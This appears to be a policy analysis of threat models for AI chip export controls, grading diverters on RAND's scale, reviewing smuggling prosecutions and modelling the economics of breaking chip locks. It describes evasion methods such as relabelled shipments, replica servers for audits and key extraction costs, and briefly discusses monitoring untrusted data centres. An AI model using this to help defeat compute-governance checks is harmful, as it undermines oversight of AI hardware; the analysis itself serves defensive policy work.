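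IAPS seems to give conflicting answers about covertly adversarial companies. In its table, it recommends exceptionally secure protection against them, but it later concludes that an imperfect location check would probably deter them, because they would struggle to keep every false location plausible. The answers are compatible if the table describes the protection needed to stop a determined attempt and the later passage describes what would discourage one. A central register of chips would make faking locations harder, because a company would need chips registered near the place where it secretly planned to use them.

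IAPS also expects location checks to affect openly adversarial attackers. They would have to build and maintain a system for faking locations, to stop regulators from acting against their smuggling networks or refusing to renew their chips' licences. An attacker completely indifferent to discovery would have no reason to do this, so the attackers IAPS describes must still care about losing future shipments, even if they may not mind public accusations.

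This matters for a company like Huawei, which IAPS lists as covertly adversarial. The United States had already put Huawei on its Entity List, which restricts what American companies may sell to it. Being caught with one more shipment might therefore do Huawei relatively little harm, while a front company that bought the chips on its behalf could lose its whole business. So the two could belong in different categories even if they took part in the same diversion.

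The definitions also leave out attackers who have little money and don't mind being discovered. A small trader in Shenzhen with no American customers or suppliers, for example, could disconnect the chips from the internet. He would spend almost nothing, like a minimally adversarial attacker, but the threat of punishment wouldn't deter him. Protection designed for rogue states would be excessive. A chip that stopped working without a renewed licence might be enough, since he probably couldn't open it.

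### The threat models behind particular designs

A separate 2024 RAND report on hardware-enabled governance mechanisms, by Kulp and colleagues, proposes an offline licence that slows a GPU to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires. Ansari reports that Kulp and colleagues warned that the H100's existing security features were designed for cloud customers who share a machine, and do not protect the GPU's own operation from physical attack. The protections they discussed were meant to make circumvention gradually more expensive, not to prevent it. They called for more research on how to keep such mechanisms secure in an adversary's possession.

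Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG) are a more ambitious proposal. The Institute for Progress's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes the basic design as a tamper-proof enclosure with an extra "guarantee processor" that can check claims about how the AI chip is used and, if desired, enforce rules. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) applies the idea to agreements between states, where a government could be the attacker.

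According to that paper, experts from several countries could check the firmware, the software and the logical design of the guarantee processor after someone else had written them. Physical defences are much harder to verify formally, and the paper considers existing ones more likely to be inadequate when the stakes are high. It suggests close collaboration to design better ones, followed by active oversight to detect tampering. Ansari quotes FlexHEG's designers as expecting that early versions may have to compromise on security and that high physical security could take several years to achieve.

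Collaborating with a prospective attacker would teach that state's engineers how the enclosure works. This may be acceptable in a treaty, where each side needs to be confident that the other hasn't hidden a backdoor. Under export controls, the United States has to trust the chip but the people who divert it don't, so the chipmaker can keep more of the design secret.

Petrie addresses a situation closer to diversion, in which the chips' location may be unknown. The holder could shield a chip from an "off" signal, so each security block needs regular authorisation to keep working. In the harder version of this threat model, a state openly tries to unlock its chips. O'Gara and colleagues also want protection against well-resourced attackers, potentially including states, but do not grade them.

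### The tiers beside OC1 to OC5

No published work seems to have used OC1 to OC5, or the matching security levels, to grade attacks on chips outside the chipmaker's control. RAND's extension of this framework to algorithmic insights doesn't cover such chips, and the draft SL5 standard assumes the chips' owner wants the protection to work.

The OC grades in the next table are therefore new estimates, based on the people, money and support each type of attacker could plausibly bring to an operation.

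| Proposed tier | What separates it from the others | Plausible grades | Where it does not line up with RAND's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ansari: commercial actors | Type of actor | OC1 to OC4 | Covers a two-person reseller and a chip company with its own laboratory |
| Ansari: well-resourced non-state actors | Type of actor | OC3 to OC4 | May exceed OC3's budget but lack the state support that comes with OC4 |
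| Ansari: states | Type of actor | Mostly OC4 and OC5 | A state can also run small operations, and few states can run an OC5 one |
| CNAS: minimally adversarial | Low spending, strong fear of discovery | OC1 to OC2 | Can include a very rich company that chooses to spend little on an attack |
| CNAS: covertly adversarial | Substantial spending, some fear of discovery | OC3 to OC5 | A secret state operation can have the resources of OC5 |
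| CNAS: openly adversarial | Very high spending, no fear of discovery | OC4 to OC5 | Has no lower counterpart for poor attackers who don't mind discovery |
| FlexHEG: a state in an international agreement | Has accepted oversight | OC4 to OC5 | RAND's grades don't record whether an attacker has agreed to oversight |
| Petrie: a state that openly unlocks its chips | No need for secrecy | OC4 to OC5 | RAND's grades don't record whether an attacker needs secrecy |

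The schemes differ because Ansari sorts attackers by type of actor, CNAS by a mixture of spending and fear of discovery, and RAND by the resources of a single operation.

Suppose ten experienced engineers in Shenzhen spend six months and $800,000 trying to extract a device key. RAND would probably grade this attempt as OC3 whether they worked for a private company or a public research institute, unless the institute also gave them substantial help from the state. Ansari's scheme would put the company's engineers in the commercial tier and the institute's in the state tier. CNAS would class them as covertly adversarial if their employer still buys chips through a distributor in Singapore and doesn't want to lose that supply. If the employer has no supply to lose, they don't fit any of the three CNAS categories well, because $800,000 doesn't amount to very high spending.

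The choice of scheme also affects the recommended defence. Under Ansari's standard, the chip should be expensive to break if the engineers work for the company, but only needs to preserve evidence if they work for the institute. It would be odd to require less protection against the same ten people because of who pays them. Ansari reasons that stopping a state's best laboratories may be unrealistic, but this doesn't apply to every team a state employs. RAND's grades are better for deciding how strong the protection has to be, while CNAS's categories help in judging whether the attacker would suffer if the attack were discovered.

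### Can tamper evidence deter a state that admits no inspectors?

Tamper-evident chips should be easier to build than tamper-proof ones because they don't have to defeat every tampering attempt. CNAS calls tamper evidence a promising and relatively feasible next step for AI chips, and thinks it could be enough where occasional physical inspections are possible. Full tamper-proofing would come later and reduce the need for inspections. CNAS estimated in 2024 that leading companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop adequate hardware security.

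Ansari compares tamper evidence to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. The IAEA combines records of declared material with site visits, remote surveillance, environmental samples and satellite images, so that a state that cheats has to worry about being caught. It therefore doesn't have to make containers impossible to open.

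*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, makes the logic more explicit with a model that it takes from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Cheating isn't worthwhile for a "covert adversary" when

*p* × *C* > *G*,

where *p* is the probability of detection, *C* is the cost of being caught, and *G* is the expected gain from cheating.

Suppose a state would gain $20 million by opening its chips, but would lose $100 million worth of supplies if caught. A probability of detection above 20% would then deter it. If inspectors visit one site in three and recognise tampering 90% of the time, the probability is 30%, which is high enough. If the state bars inspectors and nobody else sees the chips, broken seals don't increase the probability of detection.

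Deterrence can also fail when detection is certain. If the United States has already stopped selling to this state, being caught might cost the state only another $10 million, less than the $20 million it would gain. A Chinese state institute with diverted chips could be hard both to catch and to punish, because American inspectors can't enter and the institute may already be unable to buy the chips legally. It might still worry about exposing its suppliers, but better seals on the chips would do little to make that exposure more likely.

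Ansari mentions three ways to detect an attack by a state: inspections, cross-section analysis and inconsistencies in a chip register. Inspections and cross-section analysis, which involves cutting through a chip to examine its layers, both require access to the chip. A register can work from abroad, but a chip it flags as missing may not have been tampered with. Infrared images can reveal an undeclared data centre by its heat, but they can't show whether anyone has opened the chips inside.

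Tamper evidence would be more useful where the chip is supposed to be. If a diverter has left only the part with the device key in Singapore, an inspector there could find the damaged board without China's cooperation. But if the whole chip is gone, its absence reveals the diversion, and the inspector doesn't need tamper evidence.

#### The proponents' reply

Supporters of tamper evidence can answer that they assume a different attacker. Ansari writes about a signatory that attacks its own chips, and acknowledges elsewhere that the IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects. The LessWrong essay likewise assumes that the attackers are members of an agreement and want to hide any violation. Such a state has accepted inspections, so refusing to admit inspectors would itself be suspicious and could be a breach. The other members could respond without first proving that anyone had tampered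 with a chip.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, has published designs that make the same assumption. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* assumes an operator who agrees to monitoring but will exploit any gap that carries little risk of detection. This operator loses if caught once, whereas an attacker in ordinary cybersecurity can win with one successful intrusion. The proposed defences include enclosures, sensors and unannounced inspections. The author expects the defender to have the advantage in a guarded facility, even if a few kilobits a second of secret communication remain possible, but bases this judgement on only three weeks of research.

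MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* explicitly requires physical security. Guards and inspectors have to check that the monitoring devices are correctly wired and installed, but they don't have to examine the silicon closely. This allows the use of existing chips, provided the owner lets the guards in.

The reply is convincing for a treaty, but it does not cover a diverter who has signed nothing. It may partly apply to chips legally exported to China if the licence makes future sales conditional on inspections, because the buyer would then have something to lose by refusing. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* calls on-site inspections effective but costly and labour-intensive, and recommends reserving them for high-risk exports. Video inspections are cheaper, but an owner can stage them or perhaps use AI to fake the footage.

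That IAPS paper also argues that a mechanism attackers can evade can still be valuable if it makes evasion more expensive. This is a good argument for location checks, which force some diverters to pay for private lines or laboratories. It is weaker for tamper evidence in a country without inspectors, because an attacker there has no reason to spend money hiding the damage.

The penalty could instead be built into the chip. CNAS also proposes renewable operating licences, which the defender could withhold without sending anyone to China. But a state could still use the chips if it defeated the licence mechanism, so the defender would again need hardware that a state can't break.

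It is unclear whether anyone can build such hardware for AI chips. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) found limited evidence that tamper-proofing succeeds in practice. A response such as deleting the chip's keys may still be useful, because it doesn't depend on an inspector noticing the damage. But if an attacker finds a way to avoid triggering it, the defender may have no sign of the attack.

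*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes looser controls on chips with better built-in security, but only for allied and neutral countries. It excludes China and Russia because somebody there might circumvent the protections. This would limit how many chips a hostile state can buy openly, but defenders would still need to plan for that state as an attacker, because a diverter can buy chips in a permitted country and send them on.

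## Where do documented chip diverters fall on the scale?

Unlike the tiers for governed chips, which cover potential attackers, this section covers people who court documents and press investigations say have already diverted chips. The cases range from a college student with six chips to an alleged scheme worth billions of dollars. The OC grades below are again new estimates.

Diverters are so uneven across money, technical skill, organisation and state support that grading these four attributes separately is more useful than giving each operation a single grade, as RAND would. Technical skill means the ability to defeat the protection of a device or network. State support means that a government helped with the operation, for example with staff or laboratories. A government buying the chips afterwards doesn't count.

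### Five cases

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), an estimate of how much computing power smugglers have moved to China, lists a merchant in Shenzhen who handled 60 A100s, the Nvidia generation before the H100. The case comes from press reports rather than a prosecution. Selling controlled chips isn't illegal within China, so the merchant may not have broken any local law.

In November 2025, US prosecutors charged four people living in the United States with sending chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. According to the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), they bought the chips through Janford Realtor, a Florida company that never took part in a property deal. Fortune (2025) reports that, according to the indictment, they found customers in China before placing orders. Prosecutors say the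 defendants exported 400 A100s and received over $3.89 million from China. Law enforcement stopped two more shipments, one of ten supercomputers containing H100s and one of 50 separate H200s.

The facts are better established for Alan Hao Hsu and his Texas company, Hao Global, because both pleaded guilty in October 2025. The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* says Hsu and others used false shipping papers to export or try to export at least $160 million of H100s and H200s. But prosecutors estimate only about $50 million worth reached China, according to the local news site Covering Katy. Epoch AI counts 1,776 chips. CyberScoop reported that the company had sold the full $160 million worth to Chinese businesses, which seems to confuse attempted exports with completed ones.

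Prosecutors charged two other men in the same investigation. One allegedly had workers replace Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company called Sandkyan, while the export papers described the GPUs as generic computer parts. The other, who ran the American subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company, allegedly helped recruit people to inspect the relabelled goods for a logistics firm in Hong Kong.

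The largest case is the one with the replica servers. In the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 at the direction of three men: a co-founder of the American manufacturer, the general manager of its Taiwan office, and a broker named Ting-Wei Sun. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went to China within a few weeks in April and May 2025.

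Sun pleaded guilty to four counts in October 2026, according to The Indian Express's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. The manufacturer, widely believed to be Super Micro, is not a defendant. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* reports that the co-founder had not pleaded guilty and the Taiwan manager was still a fugitive, so the charges against them remain allegations.

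The last case has an alleged state customer. On 1 October 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian company called Earthmade Computer. The Justice Department announced the charges in *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026). According to Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges*, one order was for 27 servers for $7.614 million, and the servers allegedly went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then to a buyer in China. At that price, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers, or roughly 8,500 GPUs if each server held eight.

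An FBI official quoted in RedState's *America Builds It, China Gets It* (2026) said that Lui allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government". In the quoted statement, the official did not name a ministry or military unit, or allege that the government helped Lui obtain the servers.

The money column in the next table shows the grade each case would get if its whole turnover were an attack budget. The merchant's grade uses an assumed price of about $10,000 per A100, based on the Janford case ($3.89 million for 400 chips).

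| Case | Legal status | Money, if turnover were budget | Technical skill | Organisation | State support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shenzhen merchant | Press report | About $600,000: OC3 | None known | One seller: OC1 to OC2 | None known |
| Janford Realtor | Indictment | $3.89 million: OC4 | None alleged | Four people over two years: OC3 | None alleged |
| Hao Global | Guilty pleas | Over $50 million: OC5 | None beyond false paperwork | Hsu and others over eight months: OC3 | None alleged |
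| Server manufacturer's insiders | One guilty plea; two defendants still facing charges | $2.5 billion: above OC5 | None against chips; inside knowledge of the manufacturer's checks | Executives, brokers and a logistics firm over two years: OC3, perhaps OC4 | None alleged |
| Earthmade | Indictment | Over $300 million: OC5 | None alleged | Lui and unnamed partners in several countries: OC3 | Government allegedly a customer |

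Hsu ranks with an intelligence agency's top-priority operations by turnover, but his technical skill doesn't clearly reach OC1.

The insiders are a partial exception. The co-founder and the Taiwan manager could allegedly get orders approved by submitting false documents to their own company. Such access would be very useful for falsifying a chip register but wouldn't help much with extracting a device key.

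### How much could a ring spend on an attack?

Turnover is a poor measure of an attack budget because most of it pays for chips. Hsu and his company received more than $50 million from China and paid $53 million to their supplier. On those figures, they passed on almost all of their customers' money. The value of an attempted order is an even worse measure because it doesn't show that anyone had the money to pay for it. In a separate case, the Justice Department alleges that three people used the names of Thai companies as sham buyers. The Daily Signal reports that they tried to order 750 servers for about $170 million.

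Profit is a better guide, and it can still be large. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) puts the likely profits from three smuggling cases reported in the press at $140 million, an average of about $47 million. Epoch AI lists a reseller called Mike whose chips cost about $180 million from the manufacturer and sold for $230 million, leaving about $50 million before he paid for shipping, brokers and front companies. These sums are well above OC4's budget of $10 million, so the mismatch remains for the biggest sellers even after subtracting the cost of the chips.

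However, RAND's budgets cover only the attack itself. The documented diverters seem to have spent very little on technical attacks, presumably because false papers and replica servers were cheaper and often worked. If a location check threatened a business that earns $47 million, its owners would have a reason to spend several million dollars defeating the check. A ring's budget for attacking chips therefore depends partly on the defence, and a regulator who measured that budget before introducing the check would underestimate it.

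### What the diverters had to defeat

None of the five cases appears to have involved a mandatory location check on the chip, and the dates alone make one very unlikely. The conduct prosecutors describe had ended by December 2025, five months before Nvidia released even its optional Fleet Intelligence software. In June 2025, CNAS was still recommending that chip designers add location verification. In the four prosecutions, most of the chips that prosecutors identified by model were A100s, H100s or H200s, which are too old for Nvidia's attestation software.

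The diverters mostly had to get past paperwork and people. According to CNAS, Chinese sellers told journalists that they worked with several distributors, used shell companies abroad and relabelled shipments as tea or toys. Larger orders could also lead to a visit. Epoch AI describes a broker called William whose $120 million order of 2,400 chips triggered a mandatory inspection by Nvidia staff.

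Inspectors were also fairly easy to fool. In written testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen cited an investigation by The Information, which found that smugglers copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and attached them to other machines. In the server manufacturer's case, prosecutors say that the conspirators staged thousands of replicas for an audit by the manufacturer in August 2025 and later reused some of them for a Commerce Department inspection. According to prosecutors, security cameras filmed the use of a hair dryer to loosen labels and serial-number stickers so that they could be moved.

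These methods would fail against attestation, but they are only weak evidence of what else the diverters could do. Someone who can pass an inspection with a hair dryer has no reason to hire a specialist in laser fault injection, so skilled and unskilled rings would leave much the same evidence.

Skilled diverters may also get caught less often. Epoch AI's median assumption is that investigators and journalists have detected about 25% of diverted computing power, with a range of 10% to 80%, so many operations could be undocumented. That isn't evidence that those operations had laboratories, though, because until recently a laboratory wouldn't have helped them get past these checks.

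A bigger gap in the evidence is that investigators mostly describe sellers. According to Epoch AI, every known case of diversion went through middlemen. A middleman may handle a chip for a few weeks, while the buyer keeps it for years and has time to open it. Court documents often contain little about the buyers, even though their technical skill matters most for a long attack.

C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found in Chinese government records that universities and research institutions bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips, worth $1.7 million, between July 2025 and January 2026. Companies without credentials supplied the chips as part of larger contracts. Most of the buyers had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. Some universities have the equipment to examine a chip's circuits, which a trader with a warehouse almost certainly doesn't.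 C4ADS does not report that any buyer tried to open a chip.

### Can a ring buy skill, or get it from a state?

Diversion rings already hire outsiders. Prosecutors describe Sun as a "fixer", and his alleged partners used a logistics company to repack servers in unmarked boxes. In the Sandkyan case, the organisers allegedly recruited inspectors to check the goods. All of this work involves moving or hiding chips, and none of the cases includes a payment for extracting a key, altering firmware or faking a reply to a landmark.

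The equipment wouldn't be the main obstacle. The invented firm in Shenzhen spent $875,000 learning to copy a device key, which is less than 2% of the average profit in the three cases CNAS counted. If that figure is even roughly right, a successful ring could pay for several failed attempts. It could also buy the finished method from whoever discovered it, and would then need people who can follow instructions rather than experts.

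Finding a trustworthy specialist may be harder. A broker can judge a freight company by whether the boxes arrive, but might not be able to tell a competent hardware engineer from a fraud until after paying. The engineer could also report the ring. CNAS wants Congress to reward people who report export violations, modelled on a financial regulator's programme that pays 10% to 30% of the penalty. CNAS thinks some documented cases could have led to penalties of over $200 million, so the reward might be $20 million or more. That is probably far more than a ring would pay the engineer, though claiming it might be dangerous for someone living in Shenzhen.

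CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) judged that independent entrepreneurs were driving the trade more than sophisticated, state-backed networks were. It expected larger and more formal efforts as the chips became more important to the Chinese state. The trade has since grown, but the newer evidence of state involvement concerns purchases, as in the FBI's claim about Earthmade and the university contracts. None of these sources documents a state lending engineers or laboratories to a smuggling ring.

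Labels can hide this distinction. *AI chip smuggling into China* (Grunewald and Aird, 2023) uses "China-linked actors" for people whom the state merely tolerates as well as those it employs, so a smuggling ring could fit that description without having access to any state laboratory.

A state might help a smuggling ring to keep chips arriving. It could forge the replies in its own laboratory, so that the smugglers never learned how the method worked. But sharing even the forged replies is risky, because a defendant who wants a lighter sentence may tell investigators everything he knows, and two of the diverters described here have pleaded guilty. The chipmaker could then look for the forged replies and cancel the copied keys.

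A state seems more likely to attack chips it had already bought. If a state institute assigned a hundred specialists and $10 million to extracting keys, that would be an OC4 operation even if a trader had used false invoices to deliver the chips.

OC3 seems the most reasonable grade for the larger rings when planning a location check. They haven't shown OC3 skill, but they could pay for ten professionals and a $1 million project, and a check that worked would give them a reason to. OC4 would assume a hundred people and the resources of a state, and these cases provide no evidence of either. The Shenzhen merchant is probably nearer OC2. With a few hundred thousand dollars tied up in stock, he would find it easier to leave the chips offline than to pay for an attack.

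### How many chips have diverters moved?

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s to China by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total computing power. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Because newer chips are more powerful, the number of physical chips is lower:

| Source | Period | Median number of chips | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
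| CNAS | 2024 | About 140,000 | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Epoch AI | 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000–440,000 |
| Epoch AI | 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000–751,000 |
| Epoch AI | Total to the end of 2025 | 466,000 | 211,000–1,086,000 |

Epoch AI combined two estimates of how many chips were diverted. The first starts from alleged cases of diversion and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases, which gives a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents. The second multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one probably sells, which gives a median of about 700,000.

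Epoch AI based much of its second estimate on CNAS's model, so the agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent. Customs data offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but customs records can differ for other reasons.

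In 2023, Grunewald and Aird estimated that China-linked actors could smuggle about 5,500 advanced chips in 2025 if they tried, with a 95% interval of 150 to 200,000. Epoch AI's median estimate for that year is about fifty times their central figure and above the top of their interval. Their estimate took into account a general sense that large-scale smuggling is harder in practice than it seems from afar. If Epoch AI is even roughly right, smuggling was easier than they expected, and front companies and false papers were apparently enough to do it.

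A few operations may account for most of the diverted volume. The cases in Epoch AI's table of alleged diversion add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. The server manufacturer's case accounts for 141,000 of these, and Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, accounts for another 111,000. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 of them at the company's sites. Nobody has shown that the missing chips went to China, and Epoch AI's model allows that none did. But if both allegations are right, these two operations moved almost nine-tenths of the table's total. A location check that stopped every small trader would then do little to reduce the volume, and the largest operations would have the most money to spend on defeating it.

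## How does the number of chips change an attacker's grade?

Someone who steals a model's weights only has to succeed once, because further copies cost almost nothing and the owner can't take them back. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly.

A single working chip is worth much less than a stolen copy of a model's weights. Grunewald and Aird wrote in 2023 that a frontier AI lab had tens of thousands of AI chips to itself. The Straits Times' *How the Nvidia scandal exposes Chinese access to US chips* cites a 2025 report that the Chinese company DeepSeek developed a model with thousands of chips dismantled abroad and brought into China. DeepSeek did not respond to a request for comment. If those chips had needed a valid licence to run, someone would have had to defeat the licence check thousands of times or find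 one method that worked on every chip.

RAND's feasibility scores give the chance that an operation succeeds once. A team that needs a week to unlock each chip could therefore get the same score as a team that can unlock ten thousand overnight.

### Class breaks and per-device breaks

A successful attack can work on every chip of a type (a class break) or only on a single chip (a per-device break), depending largely on where the designers put the secrets and whether they can correct mistakes later. The table sorts AI chip designs by this distinction, which no published analysis seems to have done.

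| Design choice | What a successful attacker gets | Type of break |
|---|---|---|
| The same secret in every chip | A secret that works for the whole product line | Class |
| A separate random key in each chip | The identity of one chip | Per-device |
| Separate keys, all calculated from one master secret and the serial number | Every key, if the attacker finds the master secret | Class |
| Separate keys, with a copy of each in the chipmaker's database | Every key, if the attacker steals the database | Class |
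| Permanent start-up code with a flaw | A method that works until the owners replace the chips | Class |
| Updatable firmware with a flaw | A method that works until the chips receive a corrected version | Class, but repairable |

Unique device keys are the most important protection against a class break, but they have to be independent of each other. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses keys onto the H100 at manufacture, which is a suitable time to give each chip its own. If a software flaw lets any owner read their own chip's key, though, thousands of different keys offer little more protection than one shared key.

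Updatable firmware gives the chipmaker a chance to repair such a flaw, provided the owner installs the update and can't go back to the old version. But anyone who steals the key that signs updates can write firmware that every chip will accept. Permanent code avoids that risk, but an update can't fix its mistakes. Ansari cites a warning from the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, that if a cryptographic method built into the hardware becomes obsolete, the only remedy is to replace the hardware.

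Whether the chip survives the attack also matters. Suppose a laboratory can read a device key only by grinding the chip away layer by layer. If every chip contains the same key, the laboratory can destroy one chip and unlock the rest. If each chip has its own key, the method is useless to someone who wants to run the chips, because it destroys each chip whose key it recovers.

### The added cost of a usable chip

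The distinction is not always sharp. An attack might use the same instructions on every chip but still take a technician an hour each time. A cost formula can cover the whole range, using five quantities:

- *F* is the cost of finding the attack.
- *N* is the number of chips the diverter treats.
- *c* is the cost of treating each chip.
- *y* is the share of treated chips that still work afterwards.
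- *P* is the purchase price of a chip.

The diverter spends *F* once and *c* on each of the *N* chips. The treatment also ruins (1 − *y*)*N* chips, each of which cost *P*. Dividing the total by the *yN* chips that survive gives the amount that the attack adds to the cost of each usable chip:

added cost = (*F*/*N* + *c* + (1 − *y*)*P*) / *y*

For a class break in software, *c* is close to zero and *y* is close to 1, so the added cost is little more than *F*/*N*. A physical attack on each chip has a higher *c* and probably a lower *y*.

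The next table assumes that *F* is $10 million, *c* is $2,000 and *P* is $30,000. The value of *F* equals RAND's budget for an OC4 operation. Repair prices in Shenzhen are a rough guide to *c*. Notebookcheck reports charges of up to $2,800 to repair a banned Nvidia card there, though repairing a chip is not the same as defeating its security. There is no comparable evidence for the survival rates.

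| Chips treated | Added cost if all survive | Added cost if 80% survive |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $102,000 | $135,000 |
| 1,000 | $12,000 | $22,500 |
| 10,000 | $3,000 | $11,250 |
| 100,000 | $2,100 | $10,125 |

With a hundred chips, almost the whole cost comes from finding the attack. With ten thousand chips, finding it adds only $1,000 per chip, and losing a fifth of the chips matters much more.

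Now suppose that buyers in China pay a premium, *M*, of $10,000 above the purchase price for a working chip. If every chip survives, each one contributes $8,000 towards the $10 million after the cost of treatment, so the attack breaks even at 1,250 chips. The general formula for the break-even volume is

*N* = *F* / (*yM* − *c* − (1 − *y*)*P*).

With 80% survival, the attack never breaks even. For every ten chips treated, the eight survivors bring in $80,000 in premiums, while the treatment costs $20,000 and the two ruined chips cost $60,000. Nothing remains to pay for finding the attack, however many chips the diverter has. The attack can be profitable at some volume only if the survival rate is above (*P* + *c*) / (*P* + *M*). A tamper response that destroys one chip in four could therefore defeat a commercial attacker even if the other three attempts succeed. It might not stop a state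 that wants the chips for its own use and doesn't need a profit.

The premium also has to cover the cost of smuggling. Grunewald and Aird estimated that buying through many shell companies would reduce the computing performance a smuggler gets per dollar by 20%. This is equivalent to paying 25% more for each chip, or $7,500 on a $30,000 chip. Only $500 of the $10,000 premium would be left after treatment, and the break-even volume would rise to 20,000 chips. They expected such a scheme to move about 1,500 chips in 2025. For a few large cloud companies acting as fronts, they estimated about 14,000 chips and a loss of 3%, which would put the break-even volume at about 1,400. These estimates are very uncertain (the range for the shell companies' loss is 0.4% to 96%), but on their central figures only the large fronts could recoup the cost of a $10 million attack.

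Firmware updates can make the diverter pay for an attack more than once. Suppose the chipmaker fixes the vulnerability every year, the chips can't keep running without the update, and the diverter has to find and apply a new attack each time. Over four years, *F* rises to $40 million and *c* to $8,000. With the $10,000 premium and no losses, break-even rises from 1,250 chips to 20,000, before smuggling costs.

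### What Chinese buyers pay

A premium of $10,000 per chip was realistic in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*, citing a July 2025 Financial Times investigation, puts the price of a rack of eight B200s in China at $420,000 to $490,000. Sellers could make more than $100,000 on each rack, or over $12,500 per chip. One company, Gate of the Era, had reportedly sold several hundred racks for almost $400 million. At those prices, that is roughly 7,000 chips, far more than it would have needed to sell to pay for the assumed attack.

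Prices for the newer B300 have since risen steeply. According to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*, a Reuters report from April 2026, an eight-chip server cost about 7 million yuan ($1 million) in China and $550,000 in the United States, up from about 4 million yuan and $500,000 in late 2025. Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*, based on Financial Times interviews with traders, puts the price at more than 8 million yuan in China and around $400,000 in the United States. Wallstreetcn's *倒卖B300*, an article by the Chinese magazine Caijing, reports that quotes in Shenzhen had passed 17 million yuan by 10 October. Resellers quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China's Grey Market* (2026) put the price at around 22 million yuan ($3 million) by December.

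The table shows how these prices change the result if *F* stays at $10 million and *c* at $2,000. The December row uses the highest American price that Freedom Bunker gives, $1.2 million a server. Using the lowest, $770,000, would raise the premium to about $279,000.

| Prices used | US price per chip | Premium per chip | Break-even volume if all chips survive | Survival rate below which no volume is profitable |
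|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed values | $30,000 | $10,000 | 1,250 | 80% |
| Late 2025 (The Standard) | $62,500 | About $9,000 | About 1,400 | 90% |
| April 2026 (The Standard) | $68,750 | About $56,000 | 185 | 57% |
| June 2026 (Thubron) | $50,000 | About $87,500 | 117 | 38% |
| December 2026 (Freedom Bunker) | $150,000 | About $225,000 | 45 | 41% |

On the December figures, six servers would be enough to pay for a $10 million attack.

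These are mostly asking prices, and some may be fictitious. Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* reports quotes of $3 million to $3.4 million that the Washington Post collected in November. But Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China* warns that nobody had verified similar online listings and that many sellers could be middlemen or scammers. The Caijing article describes a trader who spent nearly two months looking for B300 servers to broker without completing a sale. His backer had agreed to pay him about $5,000 a server, or $625 a chip. Each middleman takes a share, so whoever pays for the attack may receive only part of the premium.

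The premium is high partly because few chips get through, so a diverter who suddenly unlocked ten thousand would have to sell them for less. The late 2025 premium may be a better guide than the December one to what a large seller could earn.

Enforcement has the opposite effect. Semafor's *Supply crunch drives Nvidia prices in China* attributes the April increase to a crackdown on smuggling and strong demand. In November, the United States added licence requirements for five countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, according to Business Standard's *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips*. Freedom Bunker reports that an unusually large number of used B300 systems then went on sale outside China, while supply inside China tightened. A diverter who can still get chips across the border may now pay less for them and sell them for more. A lock that was too expensive to break in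 2025 could therefore be worth breaking a year later, even if the lock and the attack stayed the same.

The premium affects whether an attack is profitable more than any other input. It rose about 25-fold in roughly a year, and a diverter can't control it. The effect of the other inputs depends on the number of chips. Doubling the cost of finding the attack adds $100,000 a chip for a hundred chips but only $1,000 a chip for ten thousand. At ten thousand chips, doubling the cost of treatment adds $2,000 a chip, while losing a fifth of the chips adds $8,250. The share of chips that survive is therefore the most important technical input for a large diverter, and chip designers can influence it directly.

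### Do laboratory attacks scale?

The formula can also test Ansari's claim that attacking thousands of chips one by one in a laboratory is economically implausible. Suppose that editing one chip's circuits with an ion beam takes a machine and its operator a week and costs $40,000. With ten thousand chips and no losses, the added cost is $41,000 a chip. That is more than four times the premium of late 2025, so Ansari's claim holds at those prices. But the added cost is less than the April 2026 premium and less than a fifth of the December premium.

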